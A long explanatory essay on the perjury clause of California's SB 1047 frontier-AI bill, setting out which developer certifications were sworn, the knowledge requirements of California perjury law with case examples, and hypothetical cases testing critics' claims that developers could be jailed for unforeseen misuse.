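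These rules limited who could be exposed to a perjury charge. In the bill, a "developer" was usually a company, though the warnings about jail often seemed to be addressed to anyone who builds AI. An engineer who worked on a covered model but signed neither certification would not have sworn to anything.

The filings would have gone to the Frontier Model Division, which could have charged a fee for them. The division would have reviewed the annual certifications, published a summary of its findings and advised the Attorney General on possible violations.

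### What "compliance" covered

Both filings certified compliance with "the requirements of this section", meaning all of section 22603. Many of those requirements have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the company had built the ability to shut the model down, whether it had sent the Division its protocol, whether it had sent any revised version within 10 business days, and whether it had put senior staff in charge of compliance. A false statement on one of these points would be much like a false answer on any other government form.

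Other requirements depended on what was reasonable or appropriate:

- The developer needed cybersecurity protections that were "appropriate in light of the risks", including the risk from skilled and well-funded attackers.
- The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that a developer who followed it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- The protocol had to identify tests and results that would be enough to provide that assurance, both for the model and for its derivatives.
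- The developer had to take "other reasonable measures" against unreasonable risks, and put reasonable safeguards in place before release.
- The developer could not release the model at all if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable a critical harm.

The critics' best textual argument rests on the word "derivatives." The term covered copies held by anyone, including unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies given further training up to a set amount of computing power. If a company published its model for anyone to download, strangers could make derivatives it had never seen, and the tests in its protocol still had to address the risk from them. To that extent, an officer who certified compliance was also certifying something about how the company had prepared for other people's conduct.

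The definition of "reasonable assurance" carried over from June 5. Brookings later listed the bill's "confidence threshold for safety" among the provisions that opponents had misrepresented, and the definition does rule out the most extreme reading, that a developer would have broken the law merely because some doubt remained. But it doesn't specify how much assurance short of certainty is enough, and the bill did not define "unreasonable risk" either.

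Some of this vagueness might have faded over time, though the first companies to file would have had the least guidance. The July text required the Division to issue guidance on best practices, including more specific components of the duties in section 22603. Developers would have had to consider that guidance, along with guidance from NIST and other reputable standard-setting bodies.

Whether an officer could have been convicted over such a duty depends on what prosecutors must prove about the signer's state of mind.

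### What a developer did not have to swear to

No version of the bill required developers to promise that a model would cause no harm. The annual filing allowed for some remaining danger, since developers had to describe in it which harms the model might cause and how the protocol might fail. An officer could have written that a model might help someone attack a power grid, and that the safeguards might not stop a determined attacker, and still have filed a proper certification. The bill came closest to requiring a guarantee of safety in its ban on releasing a model with an *unreasonable* risk, but an officer who certified compliance with that ban certified only that the remaining risk was not unreasonable.

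The 72-hour reports of safety incidents were not sworn, which made sense because a developer would often have had to write one before it understood what had happened. But the duty to report was part of section 22603, so an officer who knew that the company had concealed the theft of a model could not truthfully certify that it had complied with the section that year.

The bill did not require the developer to swear to the protocol when sending the Division a copy, although the later certifications covered whether the protocol met the bill's requirements and whether the developer had carried it out as written. The lead auditor had to sign the audit report, but that requirement did not include the words "under penalty of perjury".

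Neither certification covered duties outside section 22603, such as those on publishing prices for access to a model and protecting whistleblowers. Companies that operated large computing clusters had to identify certain customers and keep records, but they did not have to file a sworn certification.

### "Expanding the scope of the crime of perjury"

Critics could find official confirmation that SB 1047 was criminal legislation in the bill's digest. Each California bill opens with a digest, a summary by the Legislative Counsel, who heads the Legislature's legal office. From February to July, the digest of SB 1047 stated that the bill would impose a "state-mandated local program" by "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury".

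"Scope" in this phrase refers to the range of documents to which the existing crime of perjury applies. SB 1047 would not have changed the definition of perjury. It would have added provisions only to the Business and Professions Code and the Government Code, leaving the Penal Code, where California defines its crimes, unchanged.

The digest mentions this because the California Constitution requires the state to reimburse local governments for certain costs that it imposes on them. If people can commit a crime in a new way, counties may have to pay for more prosecutions or jail time, so the digest describes the bill as a local program. The state doesn't have to reimburse costs that arise because a law creates or changes a crime, and a closing section of SB 1047 cited this exception in stating that the state owed no reimbursement.

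That section can also be misread. The reason it gave was that the act "creates a new crime or infraction, eliminates a crime or infraction", or changes a penalty or the definition of a crime. This is a standard list of alternatives, and a bill would not need to do all of them. A reader who saw only the first few words could think that SB 1047 created a new crime.

The digest was also slightly confusing about which document was sworn. In February and on April 8, it described the annual certification and then went straight to the sentence about perjury, without mentioning the exemption certificate. Anyone relying on it would have concluded that the annual certification was sworn, which was not yet true. The April 16 amendments made this reading correct by adding the perjury wording to both the digest and the certification clause.

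The digest also described the penalty for violating the bill's own duties as civil, until the July version replaced that sentence with one authorising civil actions. The reference to perjury remained until August. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that amendments that month left only civil penalties for false statements to the authorities.

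## What must be proved to convict someone of perjury in California?

To convict someone of perjury in California, a prosecutor must prove that the person deliberately stated something false and important, and either knew it was false or knew that they had no idea whether it was true. Someone who mistakenly believed the statement was true is not guilty. Wiener told founders roughly this in July 2024. But one section of the Penal Code seems at first to contradict this rule, and the leading case on the conflict dates from 1898.

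### The elements

Section 118 of the California Penal Code defines perjury as willfully stating as true "any material matter which he or she knows to be false". It applies to people who speak under oath and to anyone who "certifies under penalty of perjury" where state law permits it, whether they sign in California or elsewhere.

Judges explain the offence to jurors with a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury* (2025). For a written certificate, the prosecutor must prove six things:

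1. The defendant certified information under penalty of perjury, in circumstances where the law permitted it.
2. The defendant willfully stated that the information was true while knowing that it was false.
3. The information was material.
4. The defendant knew that the statement was under penalty of perjury.
5. The defendant intended to certify falsely.
6. The defendant signed the certificate and delivered it to someone else, intending it to circulate as true.

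The delivery requirement comes from section 124 of the California Penal Code (2009). A false certificate that the signer never delivers is therefore not perjury, though an attempt can still be a crime. The Judicial Council cites a case in which an unsigned deposition transcript could not support a conviction for perjury but could support one for attempted perjury.

If a single charge alleges several false statements, the jurors must all agree on at least one of them. They may treat a later attempt to correct a statement as a sign that the defendant did not mean to lie.

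A companion instruction, CALCRIM's *Section 2641* (2006), deals with false affidavits under section 118a of the Penal Code. The offence involves swearing in an affidavit that one will testify to something in a court case. If the person's later testimony contradicts the affidavit, jurors may, but need not, infer that the affidavit was false. The offence does not readily apply to a form filed with a regulator.

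### Proving that a statement was false and material

Under section 118(b), a prosecutor can't prove that a statement was false solely through the contradictory testimony of one person other than the defendant. If a manager certifies that an inspection took place, a former employee's testimony that it did not is insufficient by itself, but it might be enough if the inspection log for that day is also blank. The supporting evidence can be indirect, and the prosecutor doesn't need any if the defendant's own testimony shows that the statement was false.

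This rule applies only to falsity. Knowledge usually has to be inferred from the circumstances because, as the court in *People v. Dixon* observed, no witness can testify directly to what was in another person's mind.

Section 123 makes materiality easier to prove. Defendants can be convicted even if they did not realise a false statement was material, or if it had no effect. It is enough that the statement "might have been used to affect" the proceeding. Under the standard jury instruction, information in a trial is material if it would probably influence the outcome. That test doesn't suit a government form, which may not be part of any proceeding, so courts have had to find another test for disclosure forms.

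Section 129 is stricter. Under it, a person who is legally required to make a report under oath commits perjury by knowingly delivering one that is false "in any particular". The section does not mention materiality. But it refers to reports under oath, so it is not obvious that it would apply to a certificate signed under penalty of perjury.

### Section 125 and honest belief

Section 125 of the Penal Code seems to contradict Wiener. It treats "an unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" as equivalent to a known falsehood. Read literally, this would make anyone guilty whose unqualified statement turned out to be false, because nobody can know a false statement to be true.

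A San Francisco trial judge read the law this way in the 1890s, in the case that became the California Supreme Court's *People v. Von Tiedeman*. Carl Von Tiedeman had been on trial for trying to register a forged deed. He said in his defence that a woman had fooled him by posing as the landowner, Harriet Christy. His lawyer showed him a photograph and asked whether it was the Mrs Christy he had met. "Certainly," he replied. Prosecutors said the photograph showed a different woman, Sarah Owen, and charged him with perjury. The judge told the jury that if the photograph was not of the woman he had met, Von Tiedeman could not have known that it was, and so his unqualified answer was perjury.

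The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1898. It held that the judge's reading removed criminal intent, "the vital element in every crime of perjury", and would send honest people to prison. A witness who saw John Smith somewhere on Sunday but mistakenly swears it was Saturday night has not committed a crime.

The court said that section 125 does not define a separate offence and must be read with section 118, including the word "willfully". The prosecutor must therefore show that the person spoke "with the consciousness that he did not know that it was true" and meant others to accept the statement as fact. The section is aimed at people who testify about a subject they know they are ignorant of.

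A manager might certify that a warehouse holds 400 drums of solvent when it holds 350. She is not guilty of perjury if she miscounted, or if she copied the figure from an old stock sheet that she believed, even though she could easily have checked it. But if she had no idea how many drums there were and wrote 400 because the form required a number, section 125 treats her as if she had known the figure was false.

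The standard instruction contains both rules. A defendant who "actually believed that the statement was true" is not guilty, even if mistaken. The instruction does not require the belief to be reasonable, although jurors may well doubt that anyone sincerely held an absurd belief. The sentence based on section 125 is optional, and the judge gives it on request if the evidence supports it.

The 1898 ruling is still good law. The Court of Appeal followed it in *People v. Nelson*, and the California Supreme Court relied on it in *People v. Hagen* (1998), a case about a highway patrol officer whose tax returns left out money that his wife had embezzled. The Attorney General argued that "willfully" in the perjury statute meant only that a person chose to do the act. The court disagreed, citing *Von Tiedeman* to show that perjury requires more. In August 2024, a16z wrote that the legal standard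 was willfulness, which was correct but incomplete, because section 118 also requires knowledge.

It is less clear whether a reckless false statement is perjury. In *Von Tiedeman*, the court quoted with approval a treatise that said even "reckless disregard of truth" was not perjury if the witness did not believe he was swearing falsely. The California Court of Appeal took a stricter view in *People v. Bass* (1959). Ralph Bass, on trial for possessing narcotics, testified that a doctor had given him the pills and a prescription. The doctor had never seen him before. Bass said he had been drunk and had relied on what the prescription said. The court upheld his perjury conviction, adding that "at the very least" he had spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something he did not know to be true, which "might well constitute perjury".

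That remark would worry a cautious lawyer, especially since the court contrasted Bass with people who "justifiably" believe what they say. But the conviction did not depend on it. The court thought Bass had set out to deceive and distinguished his case from an honest mistake. The two decisions are compatible if recklessness counts only when the speaker does not really believe the statement is true.

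Section 125 applies only to unqualified statements, so adding "in my opinion" helps an honest person. But *People v. Dixon* quotes an earlier ruling that someone who swears to believe something they know is false is as guilty as someone who swears that it is true.

A person who guesses and happens to be right is probably not guilty of perjury today. The court in *Von Tiedeman* thought that such a person would be guilty, but a century later, in *Hagen*, it said that perjury under section 118 requires proof of falsity. In *Yim v. Barr* (2020), the Ninth Circuit considered an argument that section 125 allows convictions without a literally false statement, but still concluded that California's offence matched the general federal definition of perjury.

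### The sentence, and who brings the charge

Perjury is a felony, and section 126 of the California Penal Code (2024) sets the term at two, three or four years. Until October 2011, people served it in state prison. Under the sentencing rule the section now cites, most people serve the term in county jail, but those with a serious or violent felony on their record still go to state prison. The Chamber of Progress was right that perjury could bring up to four years, but someone with no record would normally have served the time in jail, not prison. A judge can also grant probation.

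Under section 127, someone who willfully gets another person to commit perjury faces the same punishment as the perjurer. An executive who persuaded a subordinate to sign a certificate that both knew to be false could be liable even without signing it.

Only a public prosecutor can bring a perjury charge, usually the county district attorney, though the state Attorney General can also prosecute. An agency that receives a false form can investigate it and pass on the evidence, but it can't charge anyone. The same would have been true of the Frontier Model Division under SB 1047.

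### Flores: two boxes on a form

The case of Alfred Flores, who lied at the motor vehicle office in Covina, shows how simple a perjury case about a form can be. According to the California Court of Appeal, he held two driver's licences in slightly different names and used them interchangeably. In February 1991 the state revoked one of them after three convictions for drink-driving, and Flores signed a form confirming that an employee had told him so in person. Five months later, when he applied for a duplicate of the other licence, he lied about this history and ticked a box saying he had not applied under a different name in the past seven years.

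His signature from February made it very hard to claim an honest mistake. The lie also got him the duplicate, and he was convicted of drink-driving twice more while using it. The jury found him guilty of perjury on the licence application but acquitted him of a second count over an identity card application. The judge sentenced him to the middle term of three years in state prison and a $500 restitution fine.

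On appeal, Flores did not argue that he had believed his answers. He pointed out that the Legislature had since changed the law to require a signature under penalty of perjury only on *original* applications. The court held that this change did not excuse lies on other forms that people sign under penalty of perjury. Flores also pointed out that he had not written the date or place on his form. The court treated these omissions as harmless because the form referred to California law and other evidence showed roughly when he had signed it.

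### Hedgecock: a mayor's disclosure statements

The prosecution of Roger Hedgecock, a mayor of San Diego, was far more complicated. California officials and candidates must disclose their finances and campaign contributions in statements verified under penalty of perjury. According to the California Supreme Court's opinion in *People v. Hedgecock* (1990), prosecutors said he had used these statements to hide support from a friend, Nancy Hoover, and her business partner, Jerry Dominelli. The pair had paid more than $352,000 to a consulting firm that ran his 1983 campaign at a loss. San Diego then limited individual contributions to $250 and banned contributions from businesses.

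Some of the alleged omissions were less clear-cut. Hedgecock had disclosed a $130,000 loan from Hoover for work on his house, for example, but had not listed Dominelli and his investment firm as additional sources of the money.

His first trial ended with the jury split 11 to 1 for conviction. In October 1985 a second jury convicted him of conspiracy and 12 counts of perjury, each based on a separate filing, and acquitted him of two more. The judge gave him three years' probation, including a year in county jail. In *People v. Hedgecock* (1988), the California Court of Appeal noted that the judge had properly told the jury to acquit him of perjury if he honestly believed his statements were accurate.

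In September 1990 the Supreme Court reversed all 12 of Hedgecock's perjury convictions because the trial judge had told the jurors that his statements were material if he made them as charged. The court held that the jury should have decided whether they were material. It did not find that his statements were true or that the omissions were trivial.

The court held that an omission or error on these forms is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable person judging whether someone should hold office, or could do the job without financial bias. It rejected the Attorney General's argument that leaving out anything the law required was automatically material. On that view, a misspelled contributor's name could have been grounds for a felony charge. The court adapted its test from federal law on what companies must tell their shareholders. Justice Panelli,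 who agreed with the result, objected that voters may care about anything, so jurors applying the first half of the test would have little to guide them except their own biases.

Jurors now decide materiality in every kind of perjury case, following the California Supreme Court's decision in *People v. Kobrin*. For required disclosure forms, the judge must give them a definition of materiality that suits the form. No court ever had to define materiality for an AI developer's certification.

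In November 1990, prosecutors agreed not to try Hedgecock a third time on the perjury counts, and he accepted the conspiracy conviction and a $5,000 fine, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Hedgecock Case Ends With Compromise*. He maintained his innocence and accused the district attorney of using the courts against a political opponent. The district attorney said the remaining conviction confirmed the acts behind the prosecution. A judge then reduced that conviction to a misdemeanor and dismissed the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Officially Pulls Curtain on Hedgecock Case* (1991). Hedgecock served no jail time, but he had resigned as mayor and spent more than six years fighting the charges.

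The state's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the disclosure law, investigated him before the district attorney did. It could not charge him with perjury, so it brought a civil suit seeking nearly $1 million. It later dropped the suit in exchange for $30,000, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Hedgecock to Pay $30,000; Suit Ended*.

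## Could a wrong prediction or someone else's misuse have led to a conviction?

No version of SB 1047 would have made an honest officer guilty of perjury because a prediction turned out wrong or because someone else misused a model. Officers would have risked conviction if they lied in a certification or swore to things they knew they had no grounds for. The law was less clear about officers who had doubts and signed anyway.

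### The steps from certification to jail

Y Combinator's founders wrote that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". They did not set out their reasoning, but since they blamed the perjury penalty, it must have run roughly like this:

1. Developers must certify under penalty of perjury that they have complied with the bill.
2. If somebody misuses a model in a way its developer did not anticipate, the certification was false.
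3. A false certification is perjury, and perjury can mean jail.

The founders were right that developers would have had to certify their compliance. Brookings, which rejected the founders' conclusion, got this detail slightly wrong. It described the safety protocol as a document submitted under penalty of perjury, but the officer would have sworn to the company's compliance.

The claim about unforeseen misuse is mostly wrong. A certification described the company's own conduct and the risk that remained when the officer signed, and later misuse by other people would not change those facts. The California Legislature's July 3 text required "reasonable safeguards" against critical harm and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A safeguard can be reasonable and still fail. Most misuse would also have been irrelevant to the certification, because the bill covered only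 harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

Sometimes, though, a misuse would have shown that the certification was false. Suppose another laboratory had described an attack a month before the release, and the company had neither tested for it nor guarded against it. A court might well have found the safeguards unreasonable. The company would then not have complied, and the officer's statement that it had would have been false.

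The California Legislature's June 5 text dealt with foresight more directly, by prohibiting exemptions that overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. A risk counted as foreseeable if a developer of a comparable model, the Frontier Model Division or certain standards bodies had identified it by the time the model was released. This helped developers whose models were misused in a way that nobody had thought of. But it was hard on a developer that signed before training and released its model a year later, because a risk discovered in between could count against it, even if the discovery was made by another developer that hadn't published it. The founders could fairly have complained about this rule, although the penalty was civil and the rule was removed along with the exemption on June 20.

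The argument fails at the last step. A false certification is perjury only if the signer knew it was false, or knew that they had no idea whether it was true. A developer who failed to anticipate a misuse, as the founders describe, did not know it was coming and so lacked the state of mind that a prosecutor would have to prove.

The closest real danger was for an officer who swore to compliance knowing that nobody at the company had looked into misuse. A jury could have convicted that officer, but the crime would have been vouching for an assessment the officer knew did not exist, which is very different from "simply" failing to anticipate something.

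### Six invented cases

The following cases are hypothetical. They assume the July 3 text of the bill unless otherwise noted, and they concern what a jury could properly decide, not whether a prosecutor would bring charges.

Suppose a company tested its model against every attack that its engineers and outside specialists could think of, then released it, and an officer certified compliance. Nine months later, criminals used the model to black out a regional power grid by a method that nobody had described before. The officer could not have been convicted of perjury, because the certification was probably true, and if it was false, the officer did not know. The Attorney General could still have sued the company, and a court could have ordered it to delete the model.

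The officer would have had to be more careful with the next annual certification. By then she would have known about the blackout, and the filing would have had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause. If she had ignored the attack in that description, she could have committed perjury.

Under the April 8 text of SB 1047, a company could decide before training that its new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than an earlier model that already had a positive safety determination. An officer would then swear to the basis for this forecast. Even if the finished model turned out to be much better than the earlier one, and tests showed that it could help someone make a biological weapon, the officer could not be convicted of perjury if they had believed the forecast and reported its basis truthfully.

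Lengerich had asked in February whether it was possible to perjure a prediction. It is, but only by lying about what one expects or why. If the engineers had told the officer to expect higher scores and she had sworn that she expected lower ones, she would have been lying about what she believed on the day she signed. That would have been true whatever the model eventually scored, though the scores might have helped to expose the lie.

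The April text's good-faith clause did not mention perjury, but reporting the error within its 30-day limit would also have helped in a perjury trial, as a sign that the officer had not meant to lie. Finding the error in time would have been hard, because the text required capability tests after training only for models without a determination. A company that had claimed one had no duty to run the tests most likely to reveal its mistake.

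An officer might sign the annual certification without looking at any test results. If her head of safety has told her that the company met its duties and she believes him, she is not guilty of perjury, however careless she was. If she signs because the form is due and has no idea whether the company complied, she could be convicted under section 125.

The annual certification would have had to describe how the signing officer had checked compliance, so an officer who had checked nothing would have found it harder to hide. She could have admitted it, and the Division would presumably have asked questions, or she could have invented a review. An invented review would have been a lie about her own actions, which a prosecutor could have proved without calling an expert on AI. The separate certification due within 30 days of release would not have had to include this description, so section 125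 would probably have mattered more there.

An officer who hid a failed test could have been convicted. For example, a model might pass eleven of the twelve tests in the company's protocol but, in the twelfth, produce workable instructions for a large attack on a water system. The officer might see the result, leave it out of the annual certification, and write that the company's assessment found no serious danger. Wiener gave this kind of lie as the reason for the clause.

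The law required the annual certification to give the outcome of the company's assessment, so the officer has made a false statement about something she had to report. The test log could support the testimony of the engineer who ran the test, which would satisfy the rule that one witness alone cannot prove a statement false. A failed safety test would also very likely be material to the office that reviewed these filings.

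The perjury is complete once the officer delivers the certification, even if nobody misuses the model, the company never releases another, and no one is ever hurt. If she had reported the failure and explained why she thought the company had since fixed the problem, she would have committed no crime, even if the fix later failed.

An officer might read all the evidence and still not be sure that the protocol provides "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk. If she signs because two outside specialists and the company's lawyers tell her that it does, a conviction is unlikely but legally possible.

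If the advice persuaded the officer that the protocol probably met the standard, she believed what she signed, even if she had some doubt, and the standard jury instruction would require an acquittal. But section 125 covers people who are aware that they do not know whether their statement is true, and a prosecutor could argue that she was one of them. An email to a colleague saying "I honestly can't tell if this is enough" would support that argument. The specialists' advice would not protect her if she thought they were wrong and signed because she could point to their advice later.

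She could have reduced the risk by stating her doubts in the part of the filing that assessed how the protocol might fail. An officer who reported both the advice and her reservations would be very hard to portray as a liar.

If a startup had spent $20 million training a model and a customer had used it in a cyberattack, the founder could not have been convicted under the bill's perjury clause. The model would have fallen below the $100 million threshold, so the founder would not have had to sign a certification. A founder who wrongly thought a model fell below the threshold would not have committed perjury by failing to file either. The bill used the developer's own reasonable assessment of the cost, and a company that should have filed but did not would have broken a civil duty without making a false statement.

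Before June 5, founders had more reason to be unsure whether the bill covered them. The definition of a covered model had no dollar threshold, and it included models trained with enough computing power that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. A startup with unusually efficient methods might have struggled to tell whether its model qualified. The $100 million threshold had been in the text for about two weeks when Y Combinator's letter appeared. In July, the bill still had no dollar threshold for companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, though it did have a threshold for operations.

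### Swearing to an open-ended standard

The critics' strongest case is an officer who had doubts about signing because the bill was vague, a problem that did not depend on strangers misusing the model. The bill required an officer to swear that the company had complied, and compliance depended on words such as "reasonable", about which experts disagreed. Two honest officers could look at the same test results and disagree about whether to sign. If one signed and the model then caused a disaster, a prosecutor could accuse her of lying. The jury would hear a great deal of evidence that she had judged badly, and might have trouble separating that from evidence that she had lied.

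The argument was stronger before June 20, because until then an officer could be swearing to the basis for a forecast about a model that did not exist yet. The forecast also had to account for changes outsiders might make to the model. Under the June 5 text, a model had a hazardous capability even if the capability would appear only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models, "even before training begins". "Guarantee" overstates "reasonable assurance", but the complaint about timing was fair.

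Business groups had raised the vagueness problem in the spring without connecting it to perjury. In CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), a transcript of an April 23 hearing, Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible", citing the definitions of covered models, positive safety determinations and hazardous capability. He also objected that developers would be liable even when third parties broke through a model's safeguards. Nobody at the hearing mentioned perjury, although amendments printed a week earlier had extended it to two more filings.

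Wiener told the senators, "We're not asking for perfection," and said nobody could reduce risk to zero. He added that companies already ran the kinds of tests the bill required, and that a developer whose tests showed a model might shut down the power grid should take steps to prevent it. This is a good answer to the worry that the bill demanded a guarantee, but it is less useful to an officer who needs to know how much assurance short of perfection is enough to sign a certification.

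Precedent would not have helped her much either. Brookings pointed out that "reasonable assurance" was less well established than "reasonable care", a standard courts have applied for hundreds of years. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, called AI safety practices "live fields of science" and noted that outsiders did not even know what the leading companies did. An officer would therefore have had little information for comparing her company's precautions with those of its rivals.

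The knowledge requirement is the best reply to all this, because it means a vague standard mostly helps the defendant in a perjury trial. The prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company had fallen short of "reasonable assurance" and that the officer knew it. If leading researchers disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough, it would be very difficult to show that the officer knew it wasn't. Vagueness is a bigger problem in a civil suit, where a company can lose for misjudging what was reasonable even if it acted in good faith.

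This does not remove all the risk, because jurors have to infer what a person knew. They would have done so after a catastrophe, with the company's internal messages in front of them. A company whose engineers argued openly about risks would have had many more awkward messages than one whose engineers kept quiet, so the safety law would have created an unfortunate incentive not to discuss risks openly.

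The good-faith clause is a weaker reply than it looks, because it covered only mistakes about the exemption and was removed with it in June. At the April hearing, Wiener listed an amendment clarifying how the clause fitted with the rules on unreasonable exemptions, so legislators were clearly aware of the problem of honest error. They could have answered most of the vagueness objection, with little downside, by extending the clause to the other certifications and stating that an honest misjudgement was not a false statement.

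Officers could also have avoided section 125 by qualifying the statements they signed. An officer might have written that, in her judgement and based on the listed tests, the protocol met the standard. A prosecutor would then have had to show that this was not really her judgement, or that she had lied about the tests.

The Division might not have accepted such wording. The bill let it prescribe the format of the annual certification and did not specify whether an officer could qualify the central statement that the company had complied. If the form had offered only a single box to tick, the officer would have had to swear without qualification or not file. Officers who were honest but unsure would therefore still have faced a small risk, and their lawyers would have had a larger practical problem in advising them.

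### Could the Frontier Model Division have written the jury's instructions?

Ball thought the bill made this uncertainty much worse, because it allowed the Frontier Model Division to write the jury instructions for developers charged with perjury. If Ball was right, the agency that received the certifications would also have helped decide what counted as lying in them.

Ball supported this by quoting five factors that the Division had to consider when it drafted instructions. They included how rigorous the developer's protocol was, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how carefully the developer had measured the model's risks. The quotation is accurate, but it leaves out subparagraph (A), which specifies the cases for which the Division would propose instructions.

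In the April 8 text, these were "actions brought by individuals injured by a hazardous capability of a covered model". That means civil suits by victims and cannot include a perjury trial, which only a public prosecutor can bring. If Ball had been relying on this version, his reading would have been wrong.

The wording had probably changed by the time Ball wrote. The June 5 text refers to "actions involving violations of Section 22603", the section that contained the safety duties, and does not mark this phrase as a change from the May 16 text that the Senate had passed. The new wording is broader and gives Ball's reading some support. To prove that a certification of compliance was false, a prosecutor would have to show that the developer had not complied with section 22603, so a perjury trial could be said to "involve" a violation of it. Instructions on what compliance required might then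 have helped the jury.

The rest of the clause fits a civil suit by the Attorney General much better than a perjury prosecution. None of the five factors concerns what the signer knew or believed, which is the main issue in most perjury cases. One factor is whether following the protocol more fully might have avoided "a particular harm". That is relevant in a suit over an accident, but perjury does not require harm.

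Ball also overstated the Division's power. It could only submit proposals to the Judicial Council, which could adopt them "at its discretion" under the June 5 text. Wiener said at the April hearing that recent amendments had clarified the Council's authority, and those amendments may have added that phrase. The July text added that any adoption had to be consistent with the Council's usual policies and procedures.

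Even if the Council had adopted jury instructions for deciding whether a certification was false, the prosecutor would still have had to prove that the signer knew it was false. A conviction under instructions that omitted this requirement would have been open to reversal, as Von Tiedeman's was.

Ball wrote that a developer unwilling to sign "the criminal liability paperwork" could give up the exemption and take a series of precautions instead. But the April 16 text of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) already required a developer that gave up the exemption to avoid swearing to a forecast to swear to its compliance every year. Ball missed this point, which would have helped his argument.

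## How common are sworn filings in California, and how often is perjury prosecuted?

Californians routinely sign official documents under penalty of perjury, and prosecutors seldom charge anyone over them. When they do, the alleged lie is usually about a simple fact, such as where a candidate lives or whether a mechanic tested a car. Both points support the case made by SB 1047's supporters, though the rarity of prosecutions is less reassuring than it seems.

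### An ordinary clause in an unusual place

On September 24, 2024, five days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed another bill with a perjury clause. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3064* (2024) deals with firearm safety devices, which normally must pass a test at a certified laboratory before the state adds them to its approved list. The law lets a manufacturer with a device on the list ask the state to add a near-identical model, such as one in a different colour, without a new test. To do so, the manufacturer must sign a statement under penalty of perjury that identifies every difference between the two models and declares them otherwise identical.

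In the digest of AB 3064, the Legislature's lawyers wrote that the bill's new sworn form would impose a state-mandated local program by "expanding the offense of perjury", which is almost exactly what they had written about SB 1047. AB 3064 also made it a misdemeanor to give false information in certain reports about guns, and the lawyers described that as "creating new crimes". They evidently distinguished between adding a sworn form and creating a crime, which supports the modest reading of the SB 1047 digest, that the bill extended an existing crime to another document.

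The digest of AB 1078, a later California bill on licences to carry concealed firearms, contains the longer phrase "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury". The bill would require applicants from outside California to attest under oath that they were applying in the part of the state where they mainly intended to travel or spend time. SB 1047 was therefore not the only bill to require a sworn statement about the future, although applicants know their own travel plans much better than a company knows what a model it has not yet trained will do.

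The California Legislature's *CA Bus & Prof Code Section 19439* allows a state board to require people to certify their filings under penalty of perjury, and makes it a felony to willfully sign a certificate that is "materially false in any particular." Technicians who test car emissions also sign their inspection reports under penalty of perjury, according to a prosecutor in The Downey Patriot's *Smog check technician gets prison time for fraud*.

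None of this contradicts a16z's point, in August 2024, that no government had required software developers to certify the risks of their products in this way. Sworn filings were ordinary, but SB 1047 would have required them for a new kind of statement. Under AB 3064, the manufacturer swears to facts about how two of its own products differ, and the state Department of Justice then judges whether the differences call for a new test. Under SB 1047, a company officer would have sworn to both the facts and the judgement.

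A false filing can also be a crime without the perjury wording. A corporation's annual statement to California's Secretary of State does not have to be sworn, but a person who knowingly offers a false one may still be guilty of a felony under another section of the Penal Code, according to the National Law Review's *Knowingly Offering a False Annual Statement for Filing*. Similarly, anyone who knowingly makes a false certification to support a claim about underground storage tanks faces up to a year in jail or up to three years in prison, according to *Laws, Regulations, and Annotations*, published by the state's tax and fee agency, the CDTFA.

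### The missing statewide figure

The California Department of Justice's *Crime in California 2025* (2026) reports 274,566 felony arrests in the state in 2025 but gives no separate figure for perjury. An appendix sorts offences into categories by section number. It does not list section 118, the perjury section, under theft, forgery or the other likely categories, so perjury arrests are probably counted under "All Other Felony Offenses". The report classes the related crime of offering a false document for filing as theft.

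Even a separate line for perjury in the arrest statistics would miss some cases, because the California Department of Justice counts only the most serious offence when police arrest someone for several on the same day. Someone arrested for a large fraud and for the perjury that concealed it would probably be counted only under theft.

National estimates are old and rough. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Time-Honored Oath to 'Whole Truth' May Be Losing Aura* put perjury at less than 1 percent of criminal cases filed nationwide. The newspaper's *Starr's Perjury Tack a Road Less Traveled*, from the same year, put it at 1 percent of prosecutions and added that there were no comprehensive data on conviction rates. Neither article gave a source for its percentage. Even 1 percent would not be a tiny number, since 1 percent of California's adult felony arrests in 2025 is about 2,600 people.

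There are better figures for federal cases. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, lists two prosecutions and eight convictions nationwide under the general federal perjury statute in fiscal year 2026, up to May. (Convictions can outnumber prosecutions because some cases began in earlier years.) But federal prosecutors can also charge lies under other statutes, and Alonso (2014) wrote in *Perjury and False Statements* that they much more often charge people with making false statements to federal investigators or lying to a grand jury.

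These federal numbers are a poor guide to SB 1047 in any case, because state or county prosecutors would have handled any charge.

### Lies in court

The most useful local figures come from Lake County in northern California. In 2016 its district attorney, Don Anderson, set up a unit to prosecute perjury after the case of a man sentenced to 27 years for molesting a girl. She told Anderson that year that her mother had persuaded her to testify against the man, and the man was released and exonerated.

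The ABA Journal's *California DA launches special unit to address plague of perjury* described the unit as apparently the first of its kind in the country. It had one of the office's 14 deputy district attorneys and a full-time investigator. Even with staff assigned to pursue perjury, the office had charged only three people by late November, after about 40 referrals, mostly from other lawyers. Some of the other referrals may still have been open.

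The only person convicted by then was a woman on probation, who pleaded guilty to one count after giving the probation department fake written reports. The other two cases concerned a mother and her boyfriend, who had denied domestic violence when testifying in a custody dispute. According to Anderson, the mother later said she had not understood the legal definition of domestic violence. Bennett Gershman, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that testimony about whether domestic violence had occurred might be too vague to support a conviction. An AI company's officer accused of lying about "reasonable assurance" would have had at least as good an argument that the statement was too vague.

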